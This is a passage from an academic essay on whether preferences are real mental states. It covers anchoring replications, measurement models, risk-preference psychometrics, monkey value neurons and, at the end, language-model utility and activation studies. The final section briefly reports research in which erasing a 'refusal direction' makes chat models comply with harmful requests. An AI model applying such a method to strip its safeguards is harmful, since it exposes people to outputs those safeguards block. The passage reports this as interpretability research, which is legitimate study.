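Later experiments found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure at a laboratory in Los Angeles with computer-generated random numbers. In the original experiment, the correlations between the anchor and the price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In the repeat, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 when 79 students set selling prices for similar goods, and were close to zero when students said what they would pay. For simple lotteries, the highest correlation was 0.08.

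Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 25 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 asked for 20. The difference was about half the original effect in percentage terms and was not statistically significant. Maniadis and his colleagues stressed that this was a single small experiment. The research bloggers Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that it was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one, partly because nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less and had little room to fall.

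*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price people gave. For explicitly random anchors the correlation was 0.21, so a random number accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the prices people give. The effect tended to be smaller in later studies, and paying people for honest answers made no clear difference. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) varied the procedure and still found clear anchoring. The effect depended on how the anchors compared with the prices people would normally give, which fits the idea that an anchor matters mainly within a range people already have.

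So anchoring is real, but the first experiment probably exaggerated it, and the tripled prices in the table are a poor guide to how arbitrary people's valuations usually are. The remaining 96 percent of the variation could come from tastes people already had or from other accidents of the moment, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

### Answers without opinions

Survey data analyzed by the political scientist Philip Converse may be the clearest case for the strong form. In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides, but their answers were about as similar over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the similarity should have fallen with time. Converse concluded that a minority had a fixed opinion and the rest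 answered as if tossing a coin, giving what he called non-attitudes. If a fifth of people have fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, 60 percent will give the same answer in any two years, however far apart.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that answers would also vary from one interview to the next without drifting if everyone had a settled view but sometimes misread vague questions. We can't tell from repeated answers alone which explanation is right. But some non-attitudes surely exist. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion.

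John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people have a mix of considerations, rather than a fixed opinion or no opinion at all, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. This is the weak form applied to politics.

### Does practice uncover a preference?

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to explain away preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. He suggested that people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. At first they respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but with practice, feedback and real incentives their choices come to reflect what they want. On this view, experiments on inexperienced people mostly measure their early, impulsive responses.

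There is evidence that preferences are more stable when the choice is familiar. Reversals became less frequent in Grether and Cox's repeated auctions, and a field experiment that Fudenberg and colleagues cite found no anchoring in what people would pay for peanuts and sports cards. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that familiarity also explains why anchors had no effect on lotteries. But people can calculate a lottery's value without already having one in mind. The students' average price for an even chance of winning $100 was $47.35, close to the $50 that simple arithmetic gives.

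If practice uncovers an existing preference, people who start from different anchors should end up with similar prices. Ariely and colleagues tested this by auctioning the noise to groups of six to eight students. The three lowest bidders listened to it and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group converged, but groups that had first considered 10 cents did not move closer to those that had first considered a dollar. The average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups.

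Nine rounds is little practice compared with years of buying coffee, so Plott may still be right about everyday goods. But even for those, stable answers don't show that the preference existed before the practice. Franz might have developed his stored preference for cappuccino because he happened to order it in his first week at work.

### What each view predicts

The views differ on how often a person asked the same question twice will give the same answer. If nothing is stored, Franz's answers should agree only by chance, because the wording is the same, or because he remembers his first answer. On the weak form, agreement depends on how mixed his considerations are. Suppose he recalls three at random and goes with the majority. If 90 percent of what might come to mind favors flat B, he picks it 97 percent of the time, and two answers agree about 95 percent of the time. If only 60 percent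 favors it, they agree about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. The discovered preference hypothesis implies that agreement should rise with practice. A fair test has to repeat the question after he has forgotten his first answer, and it should change the irrelevant details.

On all of these views, people should give steadier answers about familiar goods, but for different reasons. Plott would say the buyer has found her preference, and a defender of the weak form would say she has more memories to draw on or has stored an earlier conclusion. Even a defender of the strong form can say she remembers what she usually pays. But Yoon and colleagues found that anchors still affected prices when they told people to think about what they had spent on similar things, so familiarity may reduce anchoring without removing it.

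The strong form has the most trouble explaining strong preferences. If it were true of all preferences, some way of asking should get people to demand more money for 10 seconds of the noise than for 60, and none of these experiments came close. The weak form explains why. If a flat is better on commute, light and quiet, Franz will choose it whether he adds up all the scores or looks only at the commute, and the order in which he recalls his reasons won't matter either. A preference is strong in this sense if most of his considerations support it, which is different from his feeling sure about it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students rated their preference for the P bet as equally strong whether or not they went on to reverse it.

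## Does a preference cause its measures, or is it a summary of them?

Franz chooses cappuccino over tea, would pay 4 euros for one, and rates it 8 out of 9. These answers might agree because a single liking for cappuccino produced all of them. Or Franz's "preference" might only be a summary of the answers, as a grade average is a summary of a student's grades. Researchers who study psychological measurement have a model for each possibility.

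### Thermometers and social status

In a reflective model, the latent variable causes its indicators:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\,\xi + \delta_i$$

Here $x_i$ is an indicator, $\xi$ is the latent variable, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of $\xi$'s effect on $x_i$, and $\delta_i$ is error. Three thermometers in one room fit this model. When the heating comes on, all three readings rise. When someone warms one thermometer in her hand, the other two readings don't change, because a reading has no effect on the room's temperature.

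In a formative model, the indicators cause or make up the latent variable:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_n x_n + \zeta$$

Each $\gamma$ is a weight, and the disturbance $\zeta$ stands for everything else that affects $\eta$. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which sociologists measure by income, education and neighborhood. A raise increases someone's status rather than resulting from it. Some researchers leave out $\zeta$, which makes $\eta$ a weighted sum of the measures.

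We can break a thermometer without changing what temperature is. If we drop income from the formula for status, we are measuring something else.

### Four indicators and one cause

Suppose a researcher records how often each of several hundred people chooses coffee, what they would pay for a cup, how they rate it and how warmly they describe it. She puts all four on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If one liking for coffee causes all four, and the errors are unrelated to it and to each other, any two indicators have only the liking in common. Their correlation is then the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for choosing, 0.7 for pricing, 0.6 for rating and 0.5 for describing, she gets these correlations:

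| | Pricing | Rating | Describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Pricing | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Rating | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to split the four indicators into two pairs. She can multiply the correlations of the two pairs each time:

$$0.56 \times 0.30 = 0.48 \times 0.35 = 0.40 \times 0.42 = 0.168$$

The products match because each contains all four loadings exactly once. The model also implies that the indicators are uncorrelated among people who like coffee equally, since only the errors still differ. Theorists of natural latents call this condition mediation.

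A formative model puts no such constraint on the data. If the correlation between choosing and describing were 0.10 instead of 0.40, the third product would be 0.042, and no single cause with unrelated errors could produce the table. But the four scores could still be added up. Similarly, sociologists could still calculate everyone's status in a country where most professors were poor and most dropouts were rich, even though the correlations would be unusual.

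### Why a good fit doesn't settle the direction

Equal products of correlations are much weaker evidence for a single common cause than unequal products are against one. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, points out that indicators in a formative model can have any correlations, so they can happen to have the ones a common cause would produce. With only three indicators, the common-cause model cannot be tested, because its three loadings are enough to match the three correlations.

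In another example, from 1978, Wood had people toss coins and treated the results as answers to a test. The tosses fit a standard reflective model of ability perfectly, though nobody has an ability to toss heads. Similarly, a model in which people differ by degree along five dimensions implies the same means, variances and correlations as one in which they fall into six distinct types.

Indicators can also affect each other without any common cause, as in a network model. Franz might order coffee often, come to think of himself as a coffee person, and so become willing to pay more for it. Paying more might make coffee feel like a treat, which leads him to order it again. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a network model of intelligence in 2006, in which abilities such as memory and vocabulary help each other grow and so become correlated. Jonas Dalege, Denny Borsboom and colleagues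 later proposed one for attitudes.

A network can reproduce all six correlations in the coffee table exactly. The strength of a link is the correlation that remains between two indicators among people who match on the other two. The links from choosing would have strengths of about 0.40 to pricing, 0.29 to rating and 0.22 to describing, and the remaining links would have strengths of 0.19, 0.14 and 0.10. Because the network and the common cause produce the same correlations, no amount of this kind of data could distinguish them.

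An experiment might distinguish a common cause from a network of indicators that affect one another. If a stomach bug puts Franz off coffee, the common-cause model predicts that all four indicators will fall together. If an experimenter raises the price he names by mentioning a high number, the common-cause model predicts that his choices and ratings will stay the same, while a network model with a link from pricing to choosing predicts that he will order more coffee.

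### Does the reflective model need something real?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the reflective model makes sense only if the latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. They give several reasons:

- If a latent variable were nothing but a score, every set of questions would define a different one. Questions $a$ and $b$ would measure one thing and questions $b$ and $c$ another, so nobody could claim that all three measure the same thing. Exams that give different questions to different students would make no sense.
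- A researcher who concludes from a test that John is more intelligent than Jane could be mistaken, and the model even gives the probability of such a mistake. She can't be wrong about their order unless there is a right answer.
- Someone might say that a "true" model is only one that fits the data. But a model with one latent variable can fit exactly as well as a model with two correlated ones. To estimate the correlation between the two, a researcher assumes that the second model is true. If "true" only means "fits", she is equally assuming the first model, which has no correlation to estimate.

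They admit that the last problem need not trouble someone who never thought the latent variables were real. Their argument resembles Dietrich and List's, that decision theory commits economists to preferences. It shows what users of a model are committed to, but not whether the model is right. Wood could have fitted his model to the coin tosses, taken the latent variable to be real, and been wrong.

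The point about mistakes is also weaker for preferences than for intelligence. A behaviorist who counts possible choices can be wrong about Franz too, but her mistake would be about his further choices, not about a hidden cause.

### From many people to one

A latent variable that explains how people differ may not explain what any one of them does. Most psychological studies test each person only once, so each person has a single, fixed value of the latent variable. Borsboom and colleagues argue that such data can't show that the variable causes anything within a person, because it doesn't vary within a person.

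Two indicators of a preference can correlate positively across people but negatively within one person. People who drink a lot of coffee probably rate it higher than people who drink little, but Franz may rate his fourth cup of the day lower than his first.

Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose answers over time had different structures, some with one latent variable and others with two or more. When they compared these people at a single moment, a model with one or two latent variables fit excellently, even if most of the people had some other structure. Borsboom and colleagues describe Einstein answering a test question about the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the question, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13, and intelligence is not one of these steps. Height does affect what a single person can reach, because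 platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man.

They allow that some latent variables may work within a person. They think that moods, arousal and perhaps some attitudes vary within one person as they do between people, and that researchers could check this by testing the same person many times. A mentalist needs this kind of evidence because she claims that Franz's preference explains his choices. She would have to record his orders, prices and ratings over a hundred days and see whether they rise and fall together.

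### The dispute over formative models

Edwards thinks formative measurement is always a mistake. One of his objections is that the indicators alone don't determine their weights. A researcher has to add at least two outcomes that the latent variable affects and find the weights that best predict them, so the weights depend on which outcomes she picks. Suppose she combines Franz's choices, prices and ratings into one index. To predict his next order, she will probably give his choices the most weight, but to predict his spending, she may give more to his prices. She then has two versions of his "preference" without having learned anything new about him.

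The scales of the indicators matter too. If people's prices typically vary by 50 cents and their ratings by 1.5 points, an index that adds cents to points depends almost entirely on the prices. The formative model also has no error term for its indicators, so a misremembered income counts as the real one.

Edwards's deepest objection is that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so if income is part of what we mean by status, it can't also cause status. Someone's money can raise her status, but the income figure she reports on a form can't. Her income also caused her to report that figure, so Edwards would treat her answer as a reflective indicator of her income.

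Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, defend part of what Edwards rejects, by separating two kinds of indicator that researchers often confuse:

- Causal indicators have real effects on the latent variable. Divorce, moving house and changing jobs expose people to stress, and the weights are estimates of how much each one does so. The disturbance stays in the equation because other things cause stress too.
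- Composite indicators are variables that a researcher adds up for convenience. Their weights don't estimate any effect, they need not have anything in common, and there is no disturbance.

Their main example uses survey answers from 483 Americans about their health. In the model they favor, recent illness and hospital stays affect how healthy people think they are, which affects how they rate their health and how satisfied they are with it. Perceived health is therefore a latent variable with both causal indicators (illness and hospital stays) and reflective indicators (ratings and satisfaction).

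Bollen had already answered the complaint about shifting weights in 2007. If the weights stand for real effects, they should be the same whichever outcomes the researcher uses, so if they shift, the model is wrong. For example, a stay in hospital might lower people's satisfaction directly, by annoying them, as well as by changing how healthy they feel. He and Adamantios Diamantopoulos later defended causal indicators at length, in what they called a minority report.

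Edwards seems right about composites, because a weighted sum isn't something researchers discover, and its parts don't cause it. But his objection about numbers on forms doesn't undermine the health model, because an answer about a hospital stay can stand for the stay itself, which may well have changed how healthy the person feels.

### Which model fits a preference?

Mentalism fits the reflective model. Franz's liking for coffee, together with his beliefs about what is on offer, causes his orders, the prices he names and his ratings, and each of these measures can have its own errors. A mentalist can also use Bollen's causal indicators. If Franz came to like cappuccino because he happened to order it in his first week at work, his early orders helped cause the liking, and his orders today are effects of it.

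Preference as a behaviorist defines it fits the formative model without the disturbance $\zeta$. If a preference is only the pattern in a person's choices, $\zeta$ has nothing left to represent. Edwards's objection about causes doesn't apply to her view, since she never claimed that the choices cause the preference. But she can't treat choosing and pricing as two measures of one thing, even when a preference reversal makes one of them look biased.

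A constructed preference doesn't fit either model well. Suppose people differ in how much they care about the taste of coffee ($a$) and how much they need caffeine ($b$), and that $a$ and $b$ are unrelated and vary equally across people. Choosing brings taste to mind and pricing brings caffeine to mind:

$$\text{choice} = 0.8a + 0.2b, \qquad \text{price} = 0.2a + 0.8b$$

The two answers then have a correlation of 0.47. A researcher could explain this by a single liking for coffee, with a loading of 0.69 for each answer, but the person has no such liking before being asked, only two likings and two ways of combining them. This isn't a formative model either, because the causes run from the person to the answers.

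If people also try to be consistent with what they have already said, as in the wine experiment, their answers form a network, because the first one affects the next.

### One preference for risk?

The best-studied case is risk preference, a person's general willingness to take risks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a full day of tests. They collected 39 measures:

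- 22 scores from questionnaires, such as how likely people would be to go white-water rafting
- 9 scores from choice tasks, most of which paid real money
- 8 scores from reports of risky activities, such as smoking and gambling

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) later pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. The table gives the average correlations from both studies.

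| Two measures | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Both activity reports | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Both choice tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Questionnaire and activity report | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Questionnaire and choice task | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Choice task and activity report | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

We can try the test of products on two questionnaires and two choice tasks. In the pooled data, multiplying the correlation between the questionnaires by the correlation between the choice tasks gives 0.41 × 0.20, or about 0.08. If we instead pair each questionnaire with a choice task and multiply those two correlations, we get about 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. These are averages over many different measures, so the check is rough, but an eightfold difference is hard to reconcile with a single cause. The two questionnaires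 might still share something besides risk preference, such as how people like to describe themselves.

Noise explains only part of the gap. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability (the share of the differences between people that isn't random error) of 0.61 for questionnaires and 0.25 for choice tasks. With those reliabilities, a questionnaire and a choice task can't correlate above about 0.39, the square root of 0.61 × 0.25, even if they measure the same thing. The observed correlation is about a quarter of that. In their analysis, reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in correlations between measures. Whether two measures were of the same kind and about the same area of life mattered more.

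Frey and colleagues then fitted a model with seven narrow factors and one general factor, R, that could affect every measure. R affected many of the questionnaires and activity reports but hardly any of the choice tasks. All eight factors together explained 31 percent of the variation, whereas similar models of intelligence explain about half. R accounted for 61 percent of the explained variation, or about 19 percent of the total. When the researchers set a stricter requirement for keeping a measure in the model, 13 of the 39 remained, and none was a choice task.

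R was stable, however. When 109 people repeated the tests six months later, their scores on R correlated 0.85 with the earlier ones, compared with averages of 0.68 for single questionnaires and 0.46 for choice tasks. A mentalist can reasonably take this as evidence of a lasting state of mind. But Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer different questionnaires by recalling the same episodes from their lives. Someone who remembers a rafting trip and a bad investment would then give similar answers twice without having any general attitude to risk. R is unlikely to be only a flattering self-image, because in research on impulsivity, people's self-descriptions correlated about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of them, while choice tasks correlated only about 0.1 with those descriptions.

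Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, examined six choice tasks done by the same 1,507 people. In one, people earned money by pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst, and in another they turned over cards. The researchers counted people as risk-seeking if they took more risk than would have earned them the most on average. Nobody was risk-seeking with the balloon, but 79 percent were with the cards. Only 13 percent of people were classified the same way in all six tasks, compared with 9 percent if everyone's results had been shuffled.

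How people ranked against each other in risk-taking was only weakly consistent across tasks, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.34. Pedroni and colleagues also fitted a model of risky choice with separate parameters for how a person weighs sums of money, probabilities and losses. The typical person weighed losses 1.36 and 1.64 times as heavily as gains in two lottery tasks, but only 0.43 times as heavily in the card task. They concluded that people may construct their risk preferences during the task.

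Low correlations between tasks don't establish that reading, though it is a fair one. The balloon task also requires people to learn how soon balloons burst, and some people are better at this than others. But when Pedroni and colleagues corrected for learning, the correlations barely changed.

Other studies point the same way:

- Millroth, Juslin and colleagues (2020) applied network analysis to over 70 measures of risk preference, personality and ability in a representative Swedish sample, and found that the choice tasks were only poorly related to one another.
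- Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and numeracy described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. In choice tasks there was no such link on average, and the results varied widely from task to task.
- Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, note that many studies have linked measures of risk aversion to health, wealth and occupation, while plenty of others have failed to predict real behavior.

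The evidence supports a reflective model of what people say about their risk-taking, though not conclusively. It counts against a reflective model that also covers their choices between gambles. An average of the self-reports and the choices would be a composite in Bollen's sense, and it probably wouldn't measure a single thing.

### Scales of personal values

Questionnaires about personal values have a different structure. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and arranged them in a circle where neighbors tend to go together and opposites tend to conflict. People who care more about tradition, for example, tend to care less about excitement. We would not expect this if one general factor raised people's scores on everything, so a reflective model needs a separate latent variable for each value. Even that model is hard to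 fit. In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz could distinguish only seven values in survey answers from 20 European countries, because three pairs of neighbors were too similar.

Some of the conflict between values also comes from the scoring. People differ in how highly they rate everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of her ratings. Her ten scores then add up to zero, and she can't score high on one value without scoring lower on others. If the ten scores vary equally across people, the average correlation between two values has to be −1/9, whatever people care about. The subtraction makes sense for a preference, which compares options. But a researcher who finds two values slightly opposed may have found only the effect of the subtraction.

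## Does anything inside a person or a language model correspond to its preferences?

Correlations between people's answers can be consistent with a single hidden state without showing that one exists. Researchers can also look for the state directly, in a brain or among the numbers inside a language model. A mentalist would accept an internal quantity as a preference if it predicted someone's answers however she was asked, and if changing it changed all of those answers to match. For example, a signal in Franz's brain might be high for cappuccino and low for tea. If that signal were his preference, raising it for tea should make him order tea more often, offer more money for it and rate it higher. If only his orders changed, the signal would be part of how he orders drinks, but not his preference.

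### Neurons and juice

The best-known candidate is a set of neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded these neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey picks 1 drop of grape juice as often as 3 drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. Others fired according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, so they responded about as strongly when it chose 2 drops of grape as when it chose 6 of apple. In a third group, firing depended only on which juice the monkey chose.

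These recordings show a correlation, so finding out whether the cells affect choices requires changing their activity. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe a 2020 experiment in which they passed a small electric current through the region while monkeys looked at the offers.

The current excites cells for both juices, because the cells are mixed together. The effects don't cancel, because each cell adjusts its firing to cover the range of values on offer that day. Suppose each cell's firing can vary by 10 spikes, and grape offers range from 0 to 8 in value and apple offers from 0 to 4. A spike then represents 0.8 units of value for grape but 0.4 for apple. If the current adds one spike to every cell, grape gains more value than apple, and the monkey should choose grape more often. On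 a day when apple offers have the wider range, the same current should favor apple.

The monkeys' choices shifted as predicted. Over 96 sessions at 50 microamps, the shift toward a juice had a correlation of at least 0.34 with how much wider its range of values was than the other juice's. In 33 cases the team ran two sessions back to back, keeping the same juices and electrode position and changing only the amounts on offer. The bias typically moved in the predicted direction. The correlation is modest and there were just two monkeys, but a current that only confused them would not have produced a bias that depended on the range.

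The 2022 experiment used weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamps. Its model of the monkey's choices has one number for what the juices are worth and another for how reliably the monkey acts on it:

$$P(\text{apple}) = \Phi\!\left(\eta \,\ln\frac{q_{apple}/q_{grape}}{\rho}\right)$$

Here each $q$ is the amount on offer, $\rho$ is how many drops of apple are worth one drop of grape, $\eta$ is how sharply choices switch around that point, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If $\rho$ is 3, the monkey takes 4 drops of apple over 1 of grape 87 percent of the time when $\eta$ is 4, and 72 percent of the time when $\eta$ is 2. The monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. Current during the second offer lowered $\eta$ and left $\rho$ about the same, while current during the first offer did not lower $\eta$. Since a monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, Ballesta and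 colleagues concluded that the region also helps to compare values.

For a functionalist, these cells are a good candidate for what plays the role of preference when a monkey chooses between juices. A behaviorist can accept all of these results and say that the cells produce the pattern of choices she calls the monkey's preference. Neither has much reason to agree with Padoa-Schioppa, who told WashU Medicine that people probably use the same circuit to decide whom to marry.

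### Scanning people for a common scale

In people, researchers mostly rely on brain scans that measure blood flow, so each measurement averages over many neurons. According to the review *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, reflects how much people will pay for foods in an auction. Bartra, McGuire and Kable's 2013 meta-analysis of 206 imaging studies also found that activity in this region rises with subjective value.

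The same regions respond to very different rewards. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions whether there is a common currency of value, lists money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. This is limited evidence for a common scale, because one small patch of brain could contain separate neurons for faces and for money. The review also describes stronger evidence, from a study in which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. Activity in the back part of the region tracked their exchange rate between the two.

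Researchers could also test whether a signal reflects a preference or only one kind of answer by scanning the same people while they choose between the P bet and the dollar bet, and again while they price them. If the signal favored the P bet during choosing and the dollar bet during pricing, it would be tracking each answer as the person formed it. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed would expect this result.

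### The case against value signals

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes values, meaning a single number for each good on one scale that covers food, water and free time. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to. But someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need them, and Franz can choose a flat by comparing commutes.

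They give several reasons to distrust the recordings. Value correlates with attention, surprise and how vigorously an animal acts, so a cell that tracks one of these will seem to track value. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. With only three juices in an experiment, a cell that only identifies juices will sometimes fire most for the best one by chance.

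Some cells also seem to compare options rather than value each one. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv point out that such a signal already contains the result of a comparison, so it can't be what the brain compares. But in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that cells' responses to a juice did not depend on which other juice was available. The responses do depend on the range of amounts, but when Aldo Rustichini and colleagues changed the range in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), the monkeys' preferences stayed the same. So the rest of the circuit must correct for the range, and we can't read a juice's value from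 the firing of these cells alone.

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. In one such model, an "actor" becomes more likely to repeat an action when the result is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always pulls the third lever, which is one of the two best, but the weights don't show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first. If someone removed the two best levers, the actor would have no ranking of the other two until it learned again.

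Some evidence suggests that people learn in a similar way. Suppose Franz learns to choose between two buttons, one that wins a euro 75 percent of the time and one that wins it 25 percent of the time. Separately, he learns to choose between two buttons that lose a euro 25 and 75 percent of the time. He is then offered the 25 percent winner and the 25 percent loser. In a 2015 experiment of this kind by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people tended to choose the losing button, which had been the better of its pair. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned which button to press rather than what each was worth. But someone who measures each button's value against the average of its pair would make the same mistake. The winning button is worth 25 cents in a pair that averages 50, so it scores −25, while the losing button is worth −25 cents in a pair that averages −50, so it scores +25.

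Hayden and Niv's most general objection is that nobody can measure value independently of behavior. Training people to pay attention to a food can make them choose it more often, although the food is worth no more than before, and it also changes activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. Hayden and Niv take this to suggest that the region tracks preference instead of value. Their conclusion is a problem for economists looking for a quantity called value, but mentalists about preference can welcome it.

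Hayden and Niv propose testing whether neurons encode amounts of value by checking whether those amounts add up. Neurons that encode value should respond to a new pair of offers of 0.05 ml of juice each as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had tried this. A failure would be evidence against a common scale of value, but the brain might still rank the options, and a preference needs only a ranking.

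Experiments that switch the region off have given mixed results:

- Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice choosing between juices. The relative value of the juices changed erratically and choices became more variable.
- Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part in rats and saw no effect on their choices. The same group had earlier switched off the outer part, also without effect.
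- Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, used another task with rats, who needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected region deeper in the brain.

These differences may come from the tasks. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the region for simple choices between rewards whose value they have already experienced. They suggest that the region represents how a task works, which lets an animal predict outcomes, including their value. If so, an animal could make a familiar choice from habit. Mice with the region switched off did something like this, licking on the same side or repeating their previous choice.

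### Why a mentalist need not find a preference neuron

Mentalism could still be true even if researchers never find a region that stores values. Dietrich and List accept that brain processes determine a person's mental states, but deny that these processes best explain what she does. In their example, a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. Someone could try to explain this by tracing the signals from the cat's nose to its legs, but it is easier to say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. This explanation also lets anyone predict that the cat will go to the living room if its owner lets it smell food there instead, while the neural explanation would need an enormous amount of new detail.

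Dietrich and List think the mental explanation works better because it leaves out details that make no difference. Many patterns of neural activity could amount to wanting food, and these patterns may have nothing in common that a neuroscientist would notice. They still allow neural data as evidence, for example about which apple the dinner guest wanted.

So the ranking could be spread over many cells, or differ from one brain to another, and Hayden and Niv's arguments would not count against it. Even the actor with the levers has an internal state that produces its choices and ranks one option above the others. But on this account, a preference is only whatever in a person produces her choices. To say more, a mentalist has to claim that the same state is active when she chooses, names a price and gives a rating. Recordings made only during choices cannot establish this.

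### Turning a language model's choices into utilities

Language models are easier to examine, because researchers can read and change every number inside them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of possible outcomes in text and asked which they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, because a model may favor whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and looked for the values that best fit the choices:

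$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Suppose every variance is one half, so that the square root is 1. If a model picks $x$ over $y$ 84 percent of the time, the utilities of $x$ and $y$ differ by 1. If it also picks $y$ over $z$ 84 percent of the time, the utilities of $x$ and $z$ differ by 2, and the model should pick $x$ over $z$ 98 percent of the time. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, no utilities with these variances fit all three percentages.

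The fit was better in larger models, which also contradicted themselves less often. The team concluded that models form more coherent values as they become more capable. Each answer came from a separate prompt, so a model couldn't have matched it to earlier answers, as a person in an experiment might. But people often agree in their writing that some outcomes are better than others, and larger models have learned this writing better. Their answers could therefore be coherent because they reproduce the usual human ranking. A behaviorist would count the ranking in the answers as the model's preference wherever it came from.

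To test whether the models represent utilities internally, the researchers used linear probes. A probe predicts an outcome's fitted utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading about that outcome. The probes did poorly on small models and much better on large ones. This is the same kind of evidence as the monkey recordings before anyone stimulated the cells. It shows that the activations contain information about the ranking, but the model may not use that information when it chooses.

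### Knowing what people value

Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, bases a theory on this gap between knowing and using. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judges pairs of its own answers by written principles, called a constitution, and then trains on the judgments. This training makes models safer, although it seems to add no new information about values. Young's latent value hypothesis is that models learn about human values from the text they train on but mostly don't use this knowledge when they write, and that the constitution brings it out.

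In the theory, human values correspond to a direction in activation space, which is a set of weights for summing the activations. A response's safety is its score along this direction, plus noise. The model's own writing follows a different direction, and training adds some of the constitution's direction to it. In Young's two-dimensional example, the value direction is (1, 0) and the writing direction is (0.1, 0.995), so the model is almost indifferent to safety. Adding the constitution's direction, (0.95, 0.31), to the writing direction gives (1.05, 1.305), which raises the alignment with the value direction from 0.1 to about 0.63. A bad constitution with direction (−0.8, 0.6) would lower it to about −0.40.

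This is a theory. Young reports no new experiments, and assumes that values are linear in the activations and that a well-written constitution picks out nearly the right direction. The evidence comes from other people's work. In the most relevant study, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in each of 13 chat models that controls refusal. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Changing the activations changed what the models did, as the current changed what the monkeys did. However, refusal is one kind of behavior, and a general ranking of outcomes would have to affect many kinds.

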